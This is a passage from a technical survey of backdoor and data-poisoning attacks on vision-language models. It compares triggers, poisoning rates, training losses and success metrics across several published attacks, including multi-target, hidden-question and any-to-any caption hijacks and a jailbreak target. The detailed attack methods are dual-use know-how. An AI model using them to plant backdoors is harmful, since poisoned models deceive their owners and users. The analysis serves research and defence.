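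Adding training examples that contain only one of the two triggers, with their correct answers, should remove this shortcut. On LLaVA, this worked for VL-Trojan, an attack that optimises its patch to stand out in the image features. The word alone then produced the refusal 9.3% of the time, and both triggers together produced it 98.8% of the time. With the plain noise patch, the word alone still produced the refusal 79.1% of the time, and both together 81.7%. The model had hardly learned to detect that patch, so it could not use it to distinguish inputs with both triggers from inputs with only the word.

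### Different targets suit different parts of the model

*BackdoorVLM* also varied which parts of LLaVA the training could change. These tests used the noise patch at a poisoning rate of 5%:

| Part trained | Refusal | Added phrase | Swapped concept | Different image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 99.8% | 86.8% | 41.4% | 85.6% |
| Language model | 99.6% | 91.6% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| Whole model | 99.9% | 100% | 77.1% | 98.4% |

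Training a refusal into either the vision encoder or the language model almost never failed. Making the model respond as if it had been given a different image worked nearly twice as often through the vision encoder, which can map every triggered picture to similar features. A backdoored language model still receives features of the original scene and has to ignore them. Swapping one word for another worked better through the language model because it chooses the words.

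Classifier attacks don't have this distinction between perceptual hijacks and concept swaps, because all their targets are labels from the same final layer. Someone who checks only a VLM's language model could therefore miss a perceptual hijack, and someone who checks only its encoder could miss a concept swap.

More control over training did not always bring a higher ASR. BadVision, designed specifically for vision encoders, made the model respond as if shown the *Mona Lisa* in 52.7% of cases, compared with 85.6% for ordinary training of the same encoder on poisoned data. The comparison is not quite even, since BadVision trains the encoder without the language model.

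### Why the same patch scored 0% and 98%

A patch trigger had an ASR of 98.0% in the TrojVLM tests and 0.0% in *BackdoorVLM*'s test of refusals on LLaVA. Three things differ between these experiments:

| | TrojVLM's patch baseline | Patch in *BackdoorVLM* |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's control | data and training | data only |
| Poisoning rate | apparently 10% | about 1% |
| Model | BLIP-2 | LLaVA-1.5-7B |

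The 10% poisoning rate for the main TrojVLM results is an inference from a separate test in which Lyu and colleagues varied the rate. Their figures at 10% are identical to the main results.

The poisoning rate is the most likely explanation. When *BackdoorVLM* repeated its test on LLaVA with the same patch at a rate of about 5%, the ASR rose from 0.0% to 99.0% for refusals and from 0.0% to 98.3% for an added phrase. The attacker still had no control over training, so supplying poisoned data can be enough to make LLaVA learn a patch. Longer training on the 1% dataset also raised the patch's success with these two targets. Success seems to depend on how often the patch appears during training, and 200 examples over two passes were too few.

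Control over training could still have helped in the TrojVLM tests. TrojVLM's loss, as written, averages clean and poisoned examples separately and gives the two averages equal weight. In ordinary training at a 1% poisoning rate, the poisoned average has only about 0.01 times the weight of the clean one. An attacker who can raise that weight needs fewer poisoned examples for the same effect. It is still unknown whether BLIP-2 would learn a patch at 1%, because the lowest rate Lyu and colleagues tried was 5%, at which TrojVLM's ASR was 97.3%.

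The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the training data. In *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) measured ASRs of 99.6% on Flickr8k, 81.8% on Flickr30k and 55.5% on COCO for a baseline patch attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B. A single ASR for the patch attack on LLaVA would therefore mean little without the dataset and the poisoning rate.

### An object as the trigger

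Shen and colleagues use an object already in the scene as the trigger, whereas in the earlier attacks, the attacker adds the trigger to the input. In their first attack, the attacker chooses a concept, such as "dog", and trains a small classifier to estimate how strongly the concept appears in each training image. If the score is above a threshold, the attacker inserts a preset phrase into the caption and leaves the image unchanged. The finished model adds the phrase to its output whenever an image contains a dog.

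When the trigger is a dog in the photograph, a filter that cleans up images has nothing to remove, and the attack still worked after a filter that disabled the patch triggers. But the attacker's two conditions, normal behaviour on $I$ and the target on $T(I)$, conflict for every photograph of a dog, because $T(I)=I$. An owner who tests the model on a few dozen ordinary pictures will probably include a dog and see the phrase. Choosing a rarer object makes this less likely, but the attacker still can't control who sets off the backdoor, since any user might photograph that object.

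On LLaVA, the attack success rate was 100% on Flickr8k and COCO and 95.8% on Flickr30k. CIDEr fell from 104.8 to 97.9 on Flickr8k, from 92.9 to 83.8 on Flickr30k, and from 137.8 to 118.0 on COCO. Shen and colleagues describe these results as comparable to earlier attacks. That is fair for Flickr8k but not for COCO, where the patch baseline lost only three points.

Their second attack makes a model stop naming something that never appears in the poisoned training data. To attack "cat", they first remove every example whose caption mentions a cat. They then attach a temporary layer to the model, a *concept bottleneck*, whose units each stand for a concept that a person can name. The weights of this layer show which concepts contribute most to the word "cat". If $A$ stands for the activations of the units and $\hat A$ for the same activations with those concepts set to zero, the training minimizes

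$$\lVert A-\hat A\rVert^{2}+\lambda_1\,\ell_{\text{KL}}+\lambda_2\,\ell_{\text{text}},$$

up to a constant factor in the first term. That term teaches the model to suppress the chosen concepts. The second keeps the predictions made through the temporary layer close to those of the model's normal output layer, so that the suppression carries over, and the third keeps the text sensible. Afterwards the attacker removes the temporary layer, and the published model has its original architecture.

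When Shen and colleagues showed the model images of real cats, the word "cat" was missing from 34.1% of the captions that should have contained it on Flickr8k, 70.5% on Flickr30k and 98.9% on COCO. On Flickr8k, predictions through the temporary layer omitted the word 98.9% of the time, so the suppression only partly carried over to the captions.

Concept suppression comes close to concept substitution but gives the attacker less control. The attacker chooses which concept to suppress before training, but the loss contains no replacement word. If the concept is "cat", the model may call a cat a dog or something else, and the attack success rate (ASR) measures only whether "cat" is missing. The attack therefore weakens the fixed-target assumption, but it doesn't let anyone choose a caption.

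### A new trigger for an old kind of target

Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *FreqDoor*, went back to triggers that the attacker adds, and hid theirs in the frequencies of the image. A Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. The phases carry most of a picture's layout, so FreqDoor leaves them alone and changes some of the amplitudes. Let $A_c$ be the amplitudes of the clean image and $A_s$ those of a second picture. In the selected frequency bands, the new amplitudes are

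$$(1-\alpha)A_c+\alpha A_s,$$

and elsewhere they stay the same. This is the weighted average from the blended attack, applied to the strengths of waves instead of to pixels. The change spreads over the whole image, and a small $\alpha$ makes it hard to see.

The training closely follows TrojVLM. The attacker changes only the projector and combines the next-token loss with TrojVLM's semantic preservation loss. On Flickr8k, the ASR was 99.6% for BLIP-2, 99.8% for InstructBLIP and 98.4% for a version of LLaVA. On COCO, it fell to 89.3%, 83.6% and 54.5%. Prodhan and colleagues suggest that COCO's greater variety makes the link between trigger and target harder to activate.

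These figures come from training data in which 40% of the examples were poisoned, so they are weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve by adding a few poisoned examples to someone else's data. The comparison with older attacks is also weak. The scores that Prodhan and colleagues list for those attacks on Flickr8k and COCO match those in the VLOOD paper after rounding, which suggests that they copied the results instead of rerunning the attacks under their own conditions.

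FreqDoor uses a trigger that is new for VLMs that write text, but its target is the same as TrojVLM's two years earlier, a preset phrase in an otherwise normal caption. The attacker fixes this phrase in the training data, and only the rest of the caption varies with the image. To get different words later, the attacker must retrain the model or have prepared several triggers in advance, each with its own target, as in MTAttack.

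## How success is measured when the output is a caption

An attack on a classifier succeeds if the predicted label equals the target label. With a caption, researchers have to decide what counts as a match. Some require the whole output to match the target, while others look for a phrase or a single word, compare sentence embeddings, or ask a person to judge. The same captions can get very different attack success rates (ASRs) depending on this choice.

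### Tests that look for words

*BackdoorVLM* uses a separate criterion for each of its five kinds of target:

| Target | The output counts as a success if |
|---|---|
| Refusal | it is identical to a fixed sentence |
| Added phrase | it ends with the exact phrase |
| Jailbreak | it opens with "Sure, here is" |
| Swapped concept | it has "banana" in place of "car" |
| Different image | it names the main concept of the target image |

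Exact match almost never counts a failed attack as a success. Neither of the benchmark's clean models produced the refusal sentence. But exact match would count an attack as failed if the model refused in slightly different words, even though the user gets no answer either way. This matters little for a sentence the model has memorized, but much more when the attacker chooses the caption after training, because the model has never seen the wording. None of the successful captions that Lin and colleagues give as examples repeats its target word for word, so exact match would count them all as failures.

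The jailbreak test checks only the opening words of a response, so it can count a harmless response as a success if it begins with "Sure, here is". It can also miss a response that complies with a dangerous request but opens differently.

Lyu and colleagues count a TrojVLM output as a success if the target text appears anywhere in it. The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of outputs that contain the text. If the target were "banana", an accurate caption of a fruit bowl would also count if it contained that word. The rest of the caption doesn't affect the score, so the blended-image attack could score 100% with useless captions.

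Tests that check for a single word can misjudge synonyms and short answers. In the *BackdoorVLM* test for swapped concepts, an answer such as "Yes, two of them" to a question about cars counts as a failure because it doesn't name the object. Shen and colleagues use the opposite test for their concept suppression attack, which succeeds if "cat" is missing from a caption where the clean model would have written it. A caption that mentions a "kitten" counts as a success, although it still tells the reader there is a cat.

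Shen and colleagues found that their own attack mostly made the model confuse the cat with something else, while the attacks they compared it with mostly made it use a synonym or leave the animal out. The patch attack in this comparison had an ASR of 27.3% on COCO, and much of that may be harmless rewording.

Word tests fail completely when the attacker chooses a fixed question instead of a fixed answer. *Phantasia* (Tran and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack in which a triggered image makes the model answer the attacker's hidden question instead of the user's. If the user asks for the closest object, for example, the model might name the second closest. The target answer then differs from image to image, so scoring requires a reference answer for each image and a way to compare meanings.

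### Tests that compare meanings

Lin and colleagues compare meanings with a sentence encoder $E$, a public model that turns a text into a vector. As before, $F$ is the backdoored model, $z$ the target caption and $T_z(I)$ the image with the trigger for $z$. The similarity between output and target is

$$S(I,z)=\cos\big(E(F(T_z(I))),\,E(z)\big).$$

What they call the normal ASR is the share of $N$ image-target pairs with a similarity of at least 0.6:

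$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{normal}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\left[S(I_i,z_i)\ge 0.6\right],$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They also want to know how many triggers work reliably. For each of $M$ targets, they apply the trigger to many images, calculate the normal ASR for that trigger alone, and count the trigger as effective if the result is at least 80%:

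$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{trigger}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf 1\left[\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{normal}}(z_j)\ge 0.8\right].$$

The two rates can differ widely. If every trigger works on 75% of images, the normal ASR is 75% and the trigger-level ASR is zero, whereas both are 75% if three quarters of the triggers always work and the rest never do. In a test with 200 targets and 20 images per target, the faintest trigger had a normal ASR of 53.7% but a trigger-level ASR of 29.0%.

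To choose the threshold of 0.6, Lin and colleagues compared captions from the backdoored model with captions from a clean one. For a threshold $\theta$, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of the backdoored model's captions with a similarity of at least $\theta$, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the same share for the clean model. They chose the threshold using Youden's $J$, which is the difference between them:

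$$J(\theta)=\mathrm{TPR}(\theta)-\mathrm{FPR}(\theta).$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means the threshold is no better than guessing. The backdoored and clean models' captions were easy to tell apart. With the stronger of two noise triggers, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR was 0.984, so a randomly chosen caption from the backdoored model was closer to the target than one from the clean model 98.4% of the time.

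However, this procedure finds a threshold that separates the two models, which is easier than separating correct captions from nearly correct ones. A clean model usually describes the original photograph, which is unrelated to the target. In one example, a caption about cyclists had a similarity of about 0.2 to a target about a pig. A caption with the right main object but the wrong details would probably score much higher.

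One example shows how large such an error can be. The target describes hot air balloons lit up at night. An output that placed the balloons in a "clear, sunny day" had a similarity of 0.85, slightly higher than the 0.84 for an output that correctly described a night scene.

Stock sentences may also raise the similarity score. Many target captions end with a statement that the image contains no visible text or distinguishing marks, and the backdoored model often produces nearly the same sentence. Successful outputs score 0.89 to 0.97 in the examples where the target has such a sentence and 0.80 to 0.86 in those where it does not. This comparison is only suggestive, because the targets without stock sentences also came with synthetic trigger pictures.

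The test can also reject good captions. Even when Lin and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.6 the trigger pictures on their own, only 90.0% of its captions reached the threshold. An ASR near 90% is therefore about as high as one can expect from this test, although one visible trigger reached 92.0%.

Lin and colleagues define a manual ASR, which should correct such errors. An output succeeds if a person decides that it clearly expresses the target's key meaning. They point out that an output can be close to the target in embedding space and still have the wrong meaning, or the reverse. But the person has to decide which parts of the meaning are key, and the balloons in sunshine were also judged a success under this measure. Reading every output also takes time, and the test with 200 targets produced 4,000 outputs for each kind of trigger.

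### Four captions and five tests

Suppose an attacker wants a photograph of a cook in a kitchen to get the caption "A red balloon floats over a lake at night." The table gives four invented outputs, with invented similarities to illustrate the threshold of 0.6. An output passes the phrase test if it contains "red balloon" and the word test if it contains "balloon". The human judge requires a red balloon, a lake and night.

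| Output | Exact match | Phrase | Word | Similarity | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A red balloon floats over a lake at night. | yes | yes | yes | 1.00, yes | yes |
| A scarlet balloon drifts above a dark lake under the stars. | no | no | yes | 0.80, yes | yes |
| A red balloon floats over a lake at noon. | no | yes | yes | 0.92, yes | no |
| A cook stirs soup beside a red balloon. | no | yes | yes | 0.45, no | no |
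| **ASR** | **25%** | **75%** | **100%** | **75%** | **50%** |

The ASR for the same four outputs ranges from 25% to 100%, depending on how success is measured. The phrase test and the similarity test both give 75%, but they reject different captions. The phrase test rejects the scarlet balloon caption, which is a good paraphrase, and the similarity test rejects the cook caption. A more lenient judge who ignored the time of day would also give 75%.

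### What a clean model would have written

If the trigger is a small picture of a red balloon in the corner of the photograph, a clean model might also produce the caption about the cook and the balloon, because the balloon is visible.

Lin and colleagues therefore tested a clean model on images with each of their triggers. When the trigger was a plainly visible picture, 43.33% of the model's captions passed the similarity test. For the concealed triggers, the pass rate was 0.67% and 1.67% for the two strengths of noise and 2.00% for a patch without recognisable content. These last three rates are consistent with two, five and six passes out of 300 outputs, so the differences among the concealed triggers mean little.

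Subtracting the baseline changes which trigger looks best. On the Flickr8k photographs, the backdoored model had an ASR of 92.0% with the visible picture and 86.0% with the stronger noise. If the baselines apply to the same photographs, poisoning added about 49 percentage points for the visible picture and 84 for the noise. Each of these increases is again Youden's $J$ at the threshold of 0.6.

A second baseline runs the backdoored model on images without the trigger, to check that the backdoor depends on the trigger. Lyu and colleagues report how often the target text appears with and without the trigger in question answering. On the VQAv2 dataset, one of their comparison attacks, Dynamic, produced the target text for 97.4% of triggered images and 96.8% of clean ones, so the model had learned to write the target almost regardless of the trigger.

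For some triggers, testing on ordinary inputs is not enough. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* uses a mismatch between prompt and image as the trigger, such as the word "red" with a picture of a white curtain. A model that reacted to "red" alone would still behave normally on most ordinary inputs, so the paper also measures false activations on prompts that match their images, such as "red" with a red bus.

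The jailbreak results in *BackdoorVLM* show that an ASR without a baseline can make an attack look more successful than it was. A LLaVA model poisoned with a patch trigger was jailbroken on 32.3% of inputs with the trigger and 26.1% without it, but the original, unpoisoned LLaVA was jailbroken on 35.6%. The baseline also depends heavily on the model, since the original Qwen model was jailbroken on only 7.5%.

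The benchmark does not report how clean models respond to the triggers. This omission probably matters little for a patch of random noise. But in the benchmark's version of the dual-key attack, the attacker optimises the patch to resemble the *Mona Lisa* in CLIP's embedding space, and LLaVA uses a CLIP encoder. In 8.8% of cases, the patch alone made the backdoored LLaVA respond as if it had seen the painting. A clean LLaVA might sometimes do the same, in which case part of the effect would come from the patch acting as an adversarial example rather than from the backdoor.

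### The quality of the remaining text

When the attacker wants to add a phrase to an otherwise normal caption, the rest of the caption matters too. BLEU-4 and CIDEr, the scores in the earlier tables, both count word sequences shared with human captions, and CIDEr gives more weight to rare ones. Papers usually also report METEOR and ROUGE-L. METEOR matches individual words, synonyms and paraphrases. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that both captions contain in the same order, even with other words in between.

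For question answering, the usual measure is the VQA score, which gives full marks if at least three of the human answers match the model's.

The attacker's phrase lowers these scores even if the rest of the caption is perfect. If the human caption is "a brown dog runs along a beach" and the output is "a brown dog banana runs along a beach", the output contains five sequences of four words, and only "runs along a beach" occurs in the human caption, so 20% match. Without "banana", the output would contain four such sequences, and all of them would match. ROUGE-L is less sensitive to the insertion because the human caption's seven words still appear in order among the output's eight.

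Lyu and colleagues delete the target text from outputs for triggered images before calculating the scores, and Lyu does the same in later work. This is a reasonable way to check whether the model still describes the image, but it scores a caption that no user sees. "A brown dog banana runs along a beach" gets full marks once "banana" is deleted, although any reader would notice that something is wrong. A high score therefore doesn't show that the attack is hard to notice.

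Caption quality also has to be read together with the ASR, because a model that does not respond to the trigger writes a normal caption and scores well. This happened in the VLOOD experiment where one extra loss term removed the backdoor. At an ASR of 50%, a good average quality score could hide poor captions among the outputs that contain the target text, if the rest are excellent. The share of outputs that both contain the target text and describe the image correctly would be more informative, but it cannot be calculated from the two averages.

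Scores on clean images also need to be compared with those of a model given the same fine-tuning on clean data only, because gains from fine-tuning could hide damage from the poisoning. In *BackdoorVLM*, fine-tuning on poisoned data raised CIDEr from 106 to about 126 for LLaVA and from 38 to about 138 for Qwen. The paper attributes such changes to the format and style of the answers. VQA scores fell slightly over the same training, by about 1.5 points, so the models had probably learned to write like the human captions without getting better at understanding images.

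The any-to-any attack replaces the whole caption, so deleting the target makes no sense. Lin and colleagues instead measure the model's performance on clean inputs with two question-answering benchmarks, GQA and MME. The GQA score hardly changed, going from 60.2 to 60.1 or 60.5 depending on the poisoned dataset. This suggests that the model still understands images, but it is only indirect evidence about the quality of its ordinary captions.

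### Which success rates can be compared

Comparisons are safest between attacks in one experiment that share the same kind of target, test, model and data. *BackdoorVLM* meets these conditions when it compares different image triggers for making LLaVA refuse. Lin and colleagues also meet them when they compare their attack with adapted versions of older ones, since they score all the outputs by similarity.

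For added phrases, *BackdoorVLM* counts an attack as successful only if the output ends with the target phrase, while TrojVLM's test requires only that the output contain it. On the same outputs, the success rate under *BackdoorVLM*'s criterion therefore cannot be higher than under TrojVLM's. The published rates are still not comparable, because the two papers also used different models and poisoning rates.

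Similar ASRs can measure different things. Lyu and colleagues report an ASR of 97.9% for TrojVLM on Flickr8k, which is the share of outputs that contain a phrase. Lin and colleagues report 97.6% for a version with several targets, but this is the share of outputs whose meaning is close enough to a target caption, so it does not confirm the first figure. Shen and colleagues use two definitions in one paper. In their attacks on COCO, a phrase was present in 100% of outputs under one definition, and a word was missing from 98.9% under the other.

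Similarity-based success rates are comparable only if they use the same sentence encoder, threshold and caption style. Comparing them also requires a clean-model baseline, especially when one trigger is a recognisable picture and another is noise.

The caption metric closest to a classifier's attack success rate (ASR) is the exact-match rate for a fixed refusal, since both measure how often the model returns one preset output. In an any-to-any attack, the caption only has to be similar enough to its target, so an ASR of 86% is not directly comparable with a classifier's 97%.

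## Several targets, and targets chosen after training, in vision-language models

*MTAttack*, by Wang and colleagues, applies the N-to-N attack to VLMs. With four triggers, for example, a model might describe any photograph as a speed-limit sign, a pedestrian crossing sign, a left-turn sign or a stop sign, depending on which trigger the image contains. Each target has a stock sentence, and an output counts as a success if it contains the target assigned to the image's trigger.

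Wang and colleagues argue that multi-target attacks on classifiers do not carry over to VLMs, because those attacks need a class label and a VLM has none. This is true of Marksman as published, since its generator takes a class number as input. The argument is less convincing for simpler attacks, where the attacker can replace the label with a caption. Wang and colleagues do this with several classifier triggers that they use for comparison. Their results suggest a different obstacle, which is that the model often responds to a trigger but writes the text that belongs to another one.

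### When a model confuses its triggers

Wang and colleagues call this problem inter-trigger interference. They measure it with the target confusion rate (TCR), the share of triggered inputs whose output contains one of the attacker's targets, but the wrong one. The ASR, the TCR and the share of outputs with no target add up to 100%.

The table gives their results for the VLM MiniGPT-v2 on Flickr30k. SIG adds a faint wave pattern to the image, and ReFool adds a reflection like one in a window. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the share of correct targets among outputs that contained any target.

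| Attack | ASR, one target | ASR, four targets | TCR, four targets | Correct when a target appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended image | 98.00% | 71.95% | 27.28% | 73% |
| SIG | 78.80% | 21.03% | 54.80% | 28% |
| ReFool | 89.20% | 24.78% | 61.48% | 29% |
| WaNet | 83.90% | 21.48% | 64.23% | 25% |
| VL-Trojan | 94.40% | 75.83% | 22.50% | 77% |
| MTAttack | 98.10% | 99.03% | 0.20% | 99.8% |

A short calculation shows how bad the confusion is for some of these triggers. Suppose that $N$ triggers all look the same to the model. For a given photograph, it then writes target $j$ with the same probability $q_j$ whichever trigger the photograph contains. Let $q=q_1+\dots+q_N$ be the probability that it writes any target. Averaged over the triggers,

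$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}q_j=\frac{q}{N},\qquad \mathrm{TCR}=\frac{N-1}{N}\,q .$$

If the model cannot tell four triggers apart, the TCR should therefore be three times the ASR. For WaNet, the ratio was 2.99. The model responded to the warping in about 86% of the images, but on average its choice of target was no better than a guess among the four. With ReFool, the model did only slightly better than guessing, so the fall in ASR from 89.20% to 24.78% mostly reflects wrong targets rather than missed triggers.

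Wang and colleagues trace the confusion to the vision encoder. In their plots of its features, images with different triggers overlap heavily. The victim usually leaves the encoder frozen, so the language model has little information to tell the triggers apart. The way Wang and colleagues adapted the older attacks probably made this worse. SIG's four triggers are one wave shifted by different amounts, and each ReFool trigger is a group of reflections that the model has to learn to treat alike.

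Interference also depends on the model. On LLaVA-1.5, the blended image had an ASR of 92.35% with four targets and 92.75% with eight, while SIG had only 27.93% with four. On Qwen2.5-VL, the blended image had an ASR of only 45.45% with four targets, but interference can't be the whole explanation, because the ASR was even lower, at 27.00%, with one target.

MTAttack's success rate rose slightly, from 98.10% with one target to 99.03% with four, but this may be because the four-target models were trained on more poisoned images. They had 800 for each trigger, or 3,200 in all, while the single-target models had 400. The rise is therefore not evidence that additional targets make the attack easier. ReFool lost most of its success with four targets despite having twice as many examples per trigger.

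### Separating the triggers in feature space

MTAttack computes its triggers before any data is poisoned, using the victim's vision encoder, which is often a public one such as CLIP's. The attacker then contributes poisoned examples but has no other influence on training. It is therefore a data-level attack that requires knowing which encoder the victim uses.

Let $v$ be the encoder and $T_i(I)$ an image with trigger $i$, a faint pattern the size of the image. The attacker also keeps a reference vector $p_k$ for each trigger, and one more, $p_0$, for clean images. The main loss for an image is

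$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\log\big(e^{c_{i0}}+e^{c_{i1}}+\dots+e^{c_{iN}}\big)-c_{ii}\Big],\qquad c_{ik}=\cos\big(v(T_i(I)),\,p_k\big).$$

This is the loss of a classifier with $N+1$ labels that recognises which trigger an image contains, if any. Unlike in ordinary training, the encoder stays fixed and the attacker adjusts the triggers and the reference vectors. A second loss, the squared distance between $v(T_i(I))$ and $p_i$, pulls all images with the same trigger into a tight cluster.

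Neither loss uses a caption. Most earlier attacks with optimised triggers pulled the triggered image towards real images of the target. Wang and colleagues instead move it into a region of its own, which fine-tuning then links to a text. They could therefore reuse one set of triggers for different targets. On Qwen2.5-VL, they tied the same four triggers to descriptions of people, road signs, harmful instructions or website links, and the ASR was between 94.6% and 96.8% each time. However, each change of targets required new poisoned data and another round of fine-tuning, so the pairs are fixed once training ends, as they are for colour-channel triggers in a classifier.

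The evidence that separation solves the problem is good but not complete. MTAttack leads the other attacks by a large margin on MiniGPT-v2 and Qwen2.5-VL. When Wang and colleagues tested the two losses on LLaVA with four targets on COCO, the ASR was 98.78% with only the separating loss, 98.48% with only the clustering loss and 99.43% with both. Pulling each trigger's images towards a separate point apparently keeps the groups apart almost as well as pushing them away from one another. The paper also claims that MTAttack's advantage grows with eight targets, but on Flickr30k its lead over the blended image shrank from 5.8 percentage points with four targets to 4.1 with eight.

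### Naming an object at inference time

An attacker who uses MTAttack and later wants to add a fifth road sign as a target has to poison another training run. *IAG* (Li, Xu and Zhang, 2025) lets the attacker describe the target after training, but its task, *visual grounding*, is narrower than captioning. The user names an object, and the VLM answers with the coordinates of a box around it. In one example, the user asks for the French fries, but the backdoored model gives the position of the hamburger, which the attacker has chosen.

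The trigger comes from a generator $G$, which takes the image and the attacker's description $o$ of the target:

$$T(I,o)=I+G(I,o).$$

This attack uses Marksman's formula with a description in place of the class number, so the lack of class labels in VLMs is not a fundamental obstacle. As with Marksman, the attacker trains the generator and the victim model together, so this is a training-level attack. An extra loss keeps the triggered image close to the original.

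Li and colleagues count a box as correct if its overlap with the target's box is more than half of the area that the two boxes cover together. Two equal boxes meet this limit exactly when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. On the validation images of RefCoco, a standard grounding dataset, they found:

| Model | Correct boxes on clean images, clean model | Correct boxes on clean images, backdoored model | ASR |
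|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 90.3% | 89.5% | 65.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 82.1% | 80.7% | 58.9% |
| Ferret-7B | 87.5% | 85.3% | 48.9% |

These success rates are far below MTAttack's, but the task is harder because the target changes from image to image and the model has to find it as well as respond to the trigger. Even a clean model misses 10% to 18% of the objects users ask for. Training the generator and the VLM in separate stages lowered InternVL's ASR from 65.9% to 50.1%, so the attack benefits considerably from control over training.

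IAG has no fixed list of targets, since nobody specifies the possible descriptions or boxes in advance. In practice, the attacker can choose only among the objects in the photograph, which may be few, and the model outputs only a location.

### An answer to a hidden question

*Phantasia*, by Tran and Nguyen, also makes the target depend on the image, but leaves the attacker with no choice after training. Write $q$ for the user's question and $q^{*}$ for the attacker's hidden one. The aim is

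$$F(T(I),q)=F(I,q^{*}).$$

In the main experiments, the hidden question for question answering was which colours are most prominent in the image. For captioning, it was a request for an advertising slogan inspired by the scene. The model generates each slogan from the image, so triggered photographs of a beach and a kitchen produce different slogans that the attacker did not write.

Tran and Nguyen assume the attacker controls training and use two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher learns to answer the hidden question about triggered images when it is asked that question. The student receives the same images with the user's question, but learns to give the same kind of answer as the teacher. Extra losses bring the student's word probabilities and the parts of the image it relies on closer to the teacher's.

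On triggered Flickr8k photographs, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% when measured by whether the output carried out the attacker's task, but only 20.42% when measured by similarity to a reference answer. Both figures can be right, because a scene allows many good slogans and most of them will not resemble the reference. The question about colours has fewer good answers, and its similarity-based ASR was 55.18% on VQAv2 and 73.07% on OK-VQA.

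The comparison with older attacks suggests that the new kind of target matters more than the new training method. Tran and Nguyen trained four earlier attacks on answers to the hidden question, and all four also scored 100% on the task test for captions. An adapted version of BadNets reached an ASR of 52.87% on VQAv2 and 72.66% on OK-VQA, close to *Phantasia*'s figures. Training a model on poisoned answers to a hidden question seems to be enough to teach it to answer that question.

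*Phantasia* works much like the all-to-all attack on classifiers, except that the model outputs the answer to the attacker's hidden question instead of the next digit. The outputs aren't limited to a fixed list, but anyone who wants a particular output has to find a photograph for which that output answers the hidden question.

### A rule instead of a list of pairs

In the any-to-any attack, the attacker chooses the whole caption after training. Lin and colleagues' two conditions, $F(I)\rightarrow y$ and $F(T_z(I))\rightarrow z$, must hold for any image $I$ with correct caption $y$ and any target caption $z$, even if neither the image nor the target was used in the poisoning. The second condition resembles Marksman's requirement that the classifier return $c$ for every label $c$. Marksman's attacker can train on every label, but no attacker can train on every caption, so the model has to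 generalize to captions that were not in its training data.

The model learns to ignore a photograph that contains an inserted picture and to describe the inserted picture instead. Each poisoned example shows an ordinary scene with a small second picture in it, and its caption describes only the second picture. One example might show a street with a small camel and a caption about a camel, and another a kitchen with a small spider and a caption about a spider. Because the pictures vary, the model cannot fit the poisoned captions by learning a single trigger or a single sentence.

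A pretrained VLM can already describe camels and spiders, so it can lower the loss on all the poisoned examples at once by learning which of the two pictures to describe, rather than memorizing every pair. This is a single two-way choice, much like choosing whether to output the slogan "you are under attack" in the early captioning attacks. The model then writes an ordinary caption, using abilities it gained mostly in pretraining. The attack therefore gives the attacker a large range of outputs while requiring little new learning.

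After training, the attacker can replace the visible picture with faint noise or a meaningless patch that a public vision encoder maps to similar features.

Lin and colleagues tested the attack on Flickr8k photographs, using trigger pictures absent from the poisoned data. These came from TinyImageNet or, for the last column, from CIFAR-100, whose pictures are half as wide. They counted an output as a success if its similarity to the target caption was at least 0.6.

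| Trigger | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen3-VL | MiniGPT-v2 | LLaVA-1.6, smaller pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible picture | 92.00% | 80.33% | 81.67% | 72.33% |
| Noise, stronger version | 86.00% | 77.67% | 82.33% | 55.00% |
| Patch | 87.67% | 84.33% | 85.67% | 67.67% |
| Picture on its own | 90.00% | 85.67% | 88.33% | 91.33% |

The last row gives the rate when the model sees only the trigger picture, without a photograph around it. On all three models, at least one trigger comes within a few points of this rate, so the larger pictures work almost as well inside a photograph. The rate drops much more for the smaller pictures, which LLaVA describes well on their own but often fails to describe when they are a small part of a larger image.

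The trigger's position made little difference. On LLaVA, the visible picture had a success rate of 90.33% when placed at random positions and 92.00% at a fixed position. This is consistent with the model learning to detect a foreign picture rather than only reacting to one corner of the image.

### The test on held-out pairs

To compare their attack with earlier ones, Lin and colleagues adapted three of them to write captions chosen from several targets. They then tested each attack on pairs of triggers and captions from the poisoned data and on pairs that they had held out:

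| Attack | Pairs used in training | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| TrojVLM with several targets | 97.57% | 0.00% |
| MTAttack | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| IAG | 69.42% | 37.33% |
| IAG without its reconstruction loss | 98.00% | 49.67% |
| Any-to-any, visible picture | 97.29% | 92.00% |
| Any-to-any, stronger noise | 90.57% | 86.00% |

The two zeros follow from how fixed pairings work. For MTAttack, Lin and colleagues prepared ten pairs and left the last one out of the training data. Two attackers could train on the same nine pairs but assign different captions to the tenth trigger. Apart from random variation, their models would be the same and would write the same thing when shown that trigger, which can't match both captions. Neither the trigger nor the training data contains information about which caption the attacker chose. In the any-to-any attack, by contrast, the attacker computes the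 trigger from a picture of the target, so the trigger contains that information.

The zeros therefore show that MTAttack is an N-to-N attack, which is consistent with its own paper, but not that it is a poor one. The first column matters more to an attacker who knows all the targets in advance. In that column, MTAttack scored 100.00%, compared with 97.29% and 90.57% for the any-to-any triggers.

IAG is the more informative comparison because it also accepts targets chosen after training. Its lower rates may come from the change of task. Lin and colleagues suggest that captions have longer and more complex meanings than the short object descriptions IAG was designed for. IAG also starts from text alone, while the any-to-any attack starts from a picture that already shows what the caption should describe. The any-to-any attack therefore relies more on the picture at inference time but needs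 less control over training.

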